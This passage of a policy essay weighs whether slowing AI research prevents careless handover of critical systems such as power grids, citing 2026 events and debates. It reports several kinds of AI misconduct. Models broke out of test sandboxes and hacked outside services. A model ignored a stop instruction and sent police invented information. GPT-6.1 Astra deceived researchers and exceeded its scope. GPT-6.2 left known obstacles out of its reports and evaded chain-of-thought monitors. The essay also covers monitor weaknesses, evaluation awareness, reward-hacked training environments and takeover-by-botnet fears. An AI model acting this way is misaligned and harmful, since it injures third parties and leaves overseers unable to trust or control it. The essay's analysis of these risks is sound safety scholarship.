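Extra time reduces carelessness only if somebody uses it for relevant tests and can still act on the results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections against misuse. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Some of the improvement may be due to new training methods rather than the extra weeks.

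However, giving a developer time to test a model does not necessarily give operators time to test it. OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests, has the same date as the release. A grid operator could not start testing the model on its own network until it had access.

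An operator can prepare tests while it waits for a model's release, but it can get most of the evidence it needs about that model only afterward. A developer that wants operators to use the time well could require a period of supervised operation in the contract. This would probably help the grid more than delaying the release by another month.

### Habits that pass from researchers to users

Researchers who worry about what they build might write franker manuals, advise regulators or take jobs with the companies that use AI. These steps would make handovers to AI more careful only if the researchers have good habits themselves and the users have a reason to adopt them. A utility short of staff, for example, may ignore even excellent advice.

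In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard disagree about whether anyone could slow AI research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought it impossible because businesses want to replace workers, investors want a market advantage, armies want better information and medical researchers want cures. He preferred to put the effort into safety research and a political movement for AI that benefits everyone, similar to earlier movements for consumer safety and arms control.

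Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), replied that it would be very difficult but not impossible. He thought that persuading a few leading scientists that safety is important could delay key insights into AGI by years or decades, and he cited scientists who had changed course before. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for reasons of conscience. Leo Szilard moved from physics to molecular biology when he realised how horrible atomic weapons were.

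The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat, so his example supports Hibbard at least as well as it supports Muehlhauser. Frontier research has also become less dependent on individuals since 2012. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a company of that size can replace a scientist who resigns. But a worried researcher can also influence users without resigning.

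One alternative is to build the habit into the product. OpenAI sells Astra with monitoring software similar to what it uses on its own agents. When the monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, it can interrupt the work. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the model continues, but if another company's program started the task through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Stopping the task protects even a careless operator, while review relies on people reading what they approve. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all changes received a silent approval.

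Researchers also use AI heavily, so they face the same temptations as other users. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human labour. People were still supervising them, and over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. But the company's experience that summer reflects poorly on researchers' habits.

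### Accidents during development

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was not supposed to give them direct access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that one of the models was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The company has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

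Anthropic then looked through its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It reported a further incident on 9 September. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes other cases found in a wider review. One model submitted an online form even though Anthropic had told it to stop before that step. In another run, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, but the tip ended up in the spam folder. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and found that they had minimal effect on the outside world.

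People carelessly ran capable agents without containment that matched the harm they could do. This was similar to careless handover but doesn't meet the definition used here, since nobody had put the models in charge of a critical system. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which would mean it had protected the public less well from its own agents than from its customers' agents.

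According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A grid operator might make the same mistake by concentrating its safeguards on the systems it expects to fail.

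### Control over release

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can refuse to release the model, offer it to only a few customers, or block certain uses. These measures can prevent a careless handover only if the developer notices the danger in time, accepts the loss of sales, blocks the dangerous use, and keeps anyone from stealing the weights. They also fail if operators can get an equally dangerous system from a rival.

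OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back in 2026, mostly in response to the accidents.

| Measure | What it changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but the largest run did not restart until 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Stopped training in higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
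| Limits on GPT-6 Astra | Reserved advanced hacking abilities for approved testers | In force from the release on 3 September, with wider access planned for defenders |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stopped training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled a release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

### What the training pauses changed

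During the summer pause, OpenAI isolated its riskier work more strictly from the internet and other internal networks, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the monitor raises its most urgent alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

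These changes have outlasted the two-week pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it covers. Their persistence matters more for long-term risk than the pause did, because a company that monitors every run makes its research a little slower and safer for as long as it keeps doing so.

The changes did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The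 agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training, this time without internet access.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure the result is. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, published the findings of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

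Anthropic announced its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), along with a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations. In October it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show its safeguards were reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and abandoned others. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new detection tools blocked all the cases the company had found. This is a modest achievement, because Anthropic introduced the tools in response to those cases and the next failure may look different.

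### What the limits on Astra changed

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while a small group of testers can use the full abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the release to Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to Mythos, another model with strong hacking skills.

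The limits make it harder for criminals to attack a grid with Astra. They do little to stop an operator from using Astra to run the grid, because balancing supply and demand is not a hacking task. A developer could refuse that use too, but only by restricting what customers do with the model as well as which skills they can use. Astra's monitoring comes closer to restricting use, because it can interrupt an unauthorised action in any kind of work, but it would not catch a mistake in work the operator had authorised.

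The limits also didn't require much commercial sacrifice. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the gradual release gave the company time to add computing capacity for "a very large model". A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had described sales of AI for defence against hackers, in another report, as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to trusted defenders suits that business. The release is therefore good evidence that a developer can limit a model, but weaker evidence that it would do so at a heavy commercial cost.

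### The shelved model and its successor

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability would tempt an operator to hand over a control room. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

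The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer's caution preventing careless handovers. Operators could not have given the model control of anything, so they did not need to understand its faults to be safe from them. But the effect was temporary. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, reported on the safety of GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the same generation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public.

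The successor is not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides obstacles from the user. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of good behaviour, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be an improvement on that cancelled model, since OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra.

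An omission of this kind could be serious for a grid operator. If the AI reported that it had rebalanced the network after a storm but didn't mention that one substation had failed to respond, the controllers would believe they had a reserve that they didn't have. The value of a developer's control over release depends on the standard it applies, and in November OpenAI judged this fault acceptable.

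### Whether only deployment is dangerous

The 2026 accidents show that premise 1, that the danger lies in handover and not in research, is incomplete, though they don't refute it because none came close to a catastrophe. A model that no customer could buy attacked other companies' systems while its developer was still studying it. A more capable model could do far more damage in the same way, however cautious utilities were.

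If training and testing count as deployment, restricting research also restricts deployment and can prevent some of the harm. Supporters of the futility argument might answer that running an agent with tools is already a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory, but that definition does not support their conclusion.

To include research accidents in the model of careless handover, let *r* be the probability of a catastrophe during research, and suppose restriction lowers it from 5 to 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, like the others in the model. If the risks are independent and the background risk is still 5 per cent, restriction reduces the total probability of catastrophe by 9.8 percentage points where operators are careless, compared with 7.7 points when *r* is left out. Where operators are careful, the total falls from 11.9 to 8.3 per cent, a reduction of 3.6 points instead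 of 0.9. Danger in research is therefore a reason for restriction even if Pinker and Minsky were right about how carefully people test what they install.

The choice of restriction also matters. A pause between building a system and releasing it does not prevent accidents that happen while the developer is building it. Only limits on training, or better containment during training, would reduce *r*. Containment is much less burdensome than limits on training, but OpenAI's repeated trouble with it in July and September is the main reason to doubt that it would be enough for stronger models.

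### Wang's case for learning by building

Slowing research could also make AI more dangerous by leaving people ignorant of it. Pei Wang, the AGI researcher who asked Kruel whether people should have done without fire, developed this objection in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange of letters from April 2012. Wang and Muehlhauser agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser concluded that people should speed up safety research and slow down capability research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

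Wang thought the nature of intelligence made this impossible. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that adapts will derive new goals from its experience, so its designers cannot determine its behaviour by choosing good initial goals. Its safety will depend mainly on education, meaning control over what it experiences, especially early on. Nobody can work out how to educate a system without understanding how it works, so people who do not know how to build an AGI have, in his words, "no chance" of knowing how to make it safe. He expected researchers to learn most of this from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn by raising children.

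He did not promise that education would succeed. He wrote that no one can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals, and that even a well-meaning AI could do damage through ignorance in a new situation. He concluded that nobody yet had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would harm humanity as much as risky research would.

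### Muehlhauser's replies

Wang had written that greater safety could come only from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang believed this of every subject, and gave the example of the H5N1 bird flu virus, which the virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He asked whether people should vigorously research how to make the virus even deadlier to humans, on the grounds that more research brings more safety. He said he was not comparing AGI with viruses in general, only trying to understand the principle.

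The comparison defeats the principle as Wang had stated it, because some experiments create more danger than the knowledge is worth. Flu researchers evidently thought theirs might be among them, since Fouchier and others had begun a voluntary pause of about a year that January. But the comparison does not prove that AGI research is one of those cases. Virologists can study natural flu without making it more dangerous, whereas there is no natural AGI to study. AI also has many uses besides helping people understand its dangers. Wang did not discuss the virus in his answer.

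Muehlhauser also argued that much safety work can be done before an AGI exists. For example, philosophers and computer scientists can study what people want and how to extract consistent preferences from them. He doubted that education would change an advanced AI's goals as freely as Wang supposed. An AI is more likely to achieve a final goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist attempts to change the goal. In that case, education might work on a young system but fail on a mature one.

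Readers of the dialogue discussed the comparison between AGI and a child. One said that people are terrible at raising children, and that an AGI would lack a human's physical limits and predictable drives. On that view, Wang had given a reason to abandon capability research rather than continue it. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people, not film villains. That prompted the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

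### What safety researchers have learned from working models

Much of what has happened since supports Wang. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the original evaluation into a new test that let a model either do its assigned task or try to break into the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, tried to break in 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Researchers could hardly have designed this test, or known that they needed it, without working models that had misbehaved. Astra is also a much stronger hacker than Sol, so greater ability did not make it more likely to attempt a break-in.

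Anthropic's recent work also resembles Wang's idea of education. The company found that some of its training environments had rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, so the models learned to do this regardless of what their designers intended. Anthropic is now removing or repairing those environments.

Muehlhauser was right that people could have done a good deal in advance. Isolating untrusted programs, limiting what each account can reach and keeping logs are ordinary computer security measures, and OpenAI did not need an AGI to suggest them. But his example, the study of human preferences, had little to do with these repairs. Some of the security work also depended on capable models. In September, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked its defences and found holes that its engineers had missed.

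None of this required the fastest possible progress. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold, and prioritized safety work when moving to the more secure environments. Wang's argument shows that researchers need working models to study. That is a strong objection to banning experiments on existing models, but a much weaker one to delaying the next model while researchers do those experiments. As in the simple delay model, whether such a delay lowers the total risk depends on how much researchers learn from it.

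Learning how models behave may also become harder as they improve. The GPT-6.2 system card, as thezvi quotes it, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Tests reveal less about how a model behaves elsewhere if it can recognise them. Astra's perfect score in the break-in test is therefore less reassuring, since thezvi considers that model highly aware of evaluations too.

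This weakens Wang's hope that people will learn to educate AI by interacting with it, and is a reason to study weaker models thoroughly before training stronger ones. But OpenAI could measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra evades its monitors only because it had built the model, and a longer study of GPT-6 Astra might not have revealed the problem.

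## Whether others would continue, and whether restriction could backfire

A developer that delays its next model to study the current one cannot make its rivals delay theirs. If they continue, the delay may achieve little or even do harm. Critics of restriction make three different claims about this, and each can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Others will do the same research | Somebody outside the restriction has the chips, skills and money, and still wants to go ahead |
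| They will be less careful | The restriction stops careful developers but not careless ones |
| Later progress will be more abrupt | Chips and better algorithms accumulate during the delay, and developers can use them all at once when it ends |

Whether others would do the research depends mainly on whom the restriction covers. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI could continue similar work. If American law stopped both companies, Chinese developers could continue, though they might take longer. A worldwide agreement would leave only secret projects, which would have to hide their chips.

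Restriction does not backfire just because rivals continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's system would have a 15 per cent chance. If both companies build their systems and the chances are independent, the total risk is about 19 per cent. If the careful company stops and the careless one carries on as before, the risk falls to 15 per cent.

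The restriction backfires only if it raises the risk from the careless company's system above 19 per cent. This could happen if engineers and investors left the careful company for the careless one, which then went faster. The careless company might also lose safety methods that it would have copied from its rival.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

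Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also be unable to do safety research at the frontier. This argument holds only if rivals would continue and would be less careful. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

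In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

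The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. First, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it has done at least as well. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

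Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, so a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay. If every company adopted the same rule, it would help preserve good safeguards once they all had them, but it would do little to get companies to adopt them in the first place, because each could truthfully say it was waiting for the others.

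The policy is good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, expected others to continue, but weaker evidence that they would have. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing that they would. The policy change may even have made others more likely to continue. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes critics who thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

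Restraint can spread too. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require published safety frameworks. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a pause. Anthropic's new policy allows but does not require it to stop. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has since postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

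### Calls for coordinated restraint

If companies continue mainly because they expect each other to, an agreement could change what all of them do. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for this kind of coordinated restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a plan for it.

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models could not act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed an extra year or two of work on making models behave as intended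 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
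- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The evaluators matter for the rest of the plan because a company is more likely to slow down if it can tell whether its rivals have. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also didn't want to rely on China's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models better against theft. If those measures worked, American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

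Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Restricting release would do nothing about accidents inside a laboratory.

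Governments were much less keen. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". This criticism had some basis, since Amodei's plan included export controls aimed at China. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this does not slow AI development.

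Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November, and that a voluntary accord between the White House and leading companies encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. By then Amodei was asking for a law to limit the pace of AI development. The law might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it.

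Three months of effort therefore produced some voluntary checks but no shared limit on speed. This supports the claim that others would continue, at least in the short term. It does not show that Chinese developers would refuse an offer of mutual restraint, because the American president had not made one.

### The case against racing

Some people want to respond to foreign competition by speeding up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI before its rivals. Supporters of racing assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

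Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then adjust them twice. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same because the game is symmetric.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the winner's advantage |
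|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, they get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

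The payoff when both sides race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes five dangers worse. AGI might pursue goals of its own, or people might use an obedient AGI to seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war. Rapid disruption might cause society to collapse, or people might gradually hand so much over to AI that they lost control. Research into making AI obey its designers would directly address only the first of these dangers. Others need laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time.

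The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead might not be enough, and spies could steal the leading model's weights. A country facing defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In the last column, however, it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

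The payoffs can show how large that influence has to be, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend them mainly as rankings. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if this country does. On the original payoffs, holding back is better only if it cuts that probability below 27 per cent. The threshold rises to 57 per cent after the first adjustment and 60 per cent after the second. The dangers of a race thus make restraint much easier to justify, unless the rival ignores it.

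Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between two countries were dangerous enough to be worth less than 0, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to race.

### Why safety research needs the ability to slow down

People who favour racing often expect safety research to make the race safe. Like Wang, they argue that researchers learn about safety by building AI, so slowing development would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only if people can act on its results.

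Carlsmith distinguishes risk evaluation from capability restraint. Tests may show that the next system will be too capable for its developer's safety methods, but this information is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping. For example, if tests revealed that a model deceived its users, a company three weeks ahead of its competitor might release it anyway to keep its lead.

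Methods for controlling potentially untrustworthy AI have the same problem. Developers can monitor such a system and limit what it does, but researchers expect these methods to work only up to some level of capability. Someone has to keep the AI below that level long enough to find better methods.

If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Competition draws people and computing power away from safety work too. A race could still produce as much safety research as slower development would if companies spent far more on it, but a company in a close race has a reason to spend that money on building stronger models instead.

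Safety researchers therefore have a reason to support some restriction even if they disagree about how large the danger is. The argument does not show how much development should slow.

### If a rival races regardless

The strongest reply in favour of racing is that a country's rival will race anyway. If so, most of the dangers of a race would exist whatever the country did, and joining in would add only a little danger while greatly reducing the chance that the rival wins. Amodei does not favour racing, but he gives a related argument for building advanced AI at all. He argues that well-built systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A country that held back might lack those defences.

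Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever the country does. They consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way. Governments had invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published the weights of many leading models. If a country starts to race because it expects its rival to, the rival may conclude that it has to race too.

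Their evidence from 2025 is already dated. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, and the American president now talks about AI as a contest to win. These changes make racing more likely, but they also make each country's behaviour depend more on what it expects the other to do, which is their main point.

The reply is also weaker against a short delay by the leading country. If the United States is a year ahead and its companies slow down for six months, they will probably still be first, provided they keep their weights secure. A delay longer than their lead would put first place at risk. Zvi argues that the American lead is large enough to make the Chinese threat a weak objection to slowing down. Amodei also counts on a lead, but wants to use it to slow down and still finish first. Neither can be sure how large the lead is, since a rival may have unreleased models.

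A country that wants its rival to slow down can also offer an agreement or threaten sabotage. Agreements need verification and penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War. They are more doubtful about deterrence, in which each country threatens to disable the other's most advanced AI projects. If data centres became too secure to hack, a country could carry out the threat only with missiles, and a mistake about what was happening in one data centre could start a war.

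### How a delay could make progress more abrupt

A delay can stop people from training stronger models while chips keep improving and factories keep making them. The resulting stock of chips is sometimes called an overhang. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, developers could follow a two-year pause with a run 16 times as large as their last one. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate for past progress, the new run would be equivalent to using 144 times the compute of the last one.

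Without the pause, developers would have reached the same capabilities in stages. A utility might have seen a moderately capable model mishandle a small network and become more cautious before anyone built a very capable one. After the pause, the utility might encounter the very capable model without that earlier experience.

However, the accumulated chips do not make that model arrive sooner in this example, because developers would have had just as much compute by the same date without a pause. The pause gives people two safer years, but they may then miss the warnings that intermediate models would have provided. In Gan's model, the faster catch-up even reduces the risk slightly, though that result is fragile.

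The size of the jump depends on what the restriction covers. If it stopped progress in algorithms as well as large training runs, the jump in the example would be 16-fold instead of 144-fold. Manufacturing only chips that cannot train frontier models would reduce it further. Companies might also buy fewer chips if training were capped, but they would still want chips to run existing models for customers.

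Whether a restriction backfires also depends on how it ends. Governments could raise the cap in steps and require several months of testing after each one, so that developers would build intermediate models instead of skipping them. This would work only if governments still controlled the chips. If an agreement collapsed because one country cheated, everyone would have a reason to use all their chips at once.

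Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that deterrence can slow AI development for a time but probably cannot halt it permanently. Sabotage can disable a large data centre, but it does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or ways to train AI across many small sites. Developers might eventually be able to surpass earlier frontier systems without large data centres.

### The doomed rock climber

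A delay that ends in a larger jump might prevent a small disaster only to cause a big one later. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make this kind of objection to safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but it would not prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, since she might break a bone if she fell now but would die if she fell from higher up.

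Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose the death toll of a failure doubles with each year of progress. If AI fails next year without safeguards, it kills 10,000 people, but if safeguards delay the failure by ten years, it kills more than ten million. It follows from these assumptions that people should not provide safety measures.

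Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply. One is the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safeguards always depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, safety would sometimes fall behind, and lapses would do more harm the later they happened.

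Others would try to limit the damage rather than prevent the failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles, although they accept that some measures do both. In the same way, handles fixed to a rock face would help a climber get higher, and she could also grab them if she fell.

The third kind of reply is to consider all the disasters, not just the first. If a terrorist is going to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. People may also learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated if a final disaster is coming anyway. They also warn that AI that seems safe may attract investment, which could bring that disaster sooner.

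### Whether the climber argument tells against restriction

Limiting capability is more like keeping the climber near the ground than giving her chalk. If AI cannot become more powerful, its first failure cannot come when it is more powerful. The argument therefore supports lasting restrictions on capability, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that its consequences could include banning certain kinds of AI research or limiting hardware.

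A temporary restriction, however, could make the first failure worse if it prevented a small failure and then ended in a sudden jump in capability, so that the first failure came from a much stronger system. The third premise would then be true of the restriction itself. But a delay can also give people time to build safeguards, such as manual controls for a power grid. It makes the first failure worse only if the jump adds more danger than the safeguards remove.

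The argument depends less on failure being certain than on the assumption that AI keeps getting stronger until it fails. Suppose that safeguards in the example give a 90 per cent chance of avoiding failure. Expected deaths are still about one million, compared with 10,000 without safeguards. To bring expected deaths down to 10,000, the safeguards would have to cut the chance of failure to about 0.1 per cent, because ten years of growth have made the failure a thousand times worse.

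If a restriction held AI at its present power, a failure in ten years would be no worse than one next year, and safeguards that postponed it would give people more safe years. The argument against safety measures therefore applies only if nobody can stop AI from becoming more powerful. Someone who accepts it has a reason to ask for restriction first and safeguards second, not to give up both.

Recent events suggest that a smaller failure can be enough to make people slow down. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it led OpenAI to pause some of its training and helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should go slower. This partly supports Cappelen and colleagues, since a stronger safeguard might have hidden the problem until a more dangerous model exposed it. But it also means that people can learn from accidents far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths, without leaving the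 public unprotected.

### Three precedents from biology

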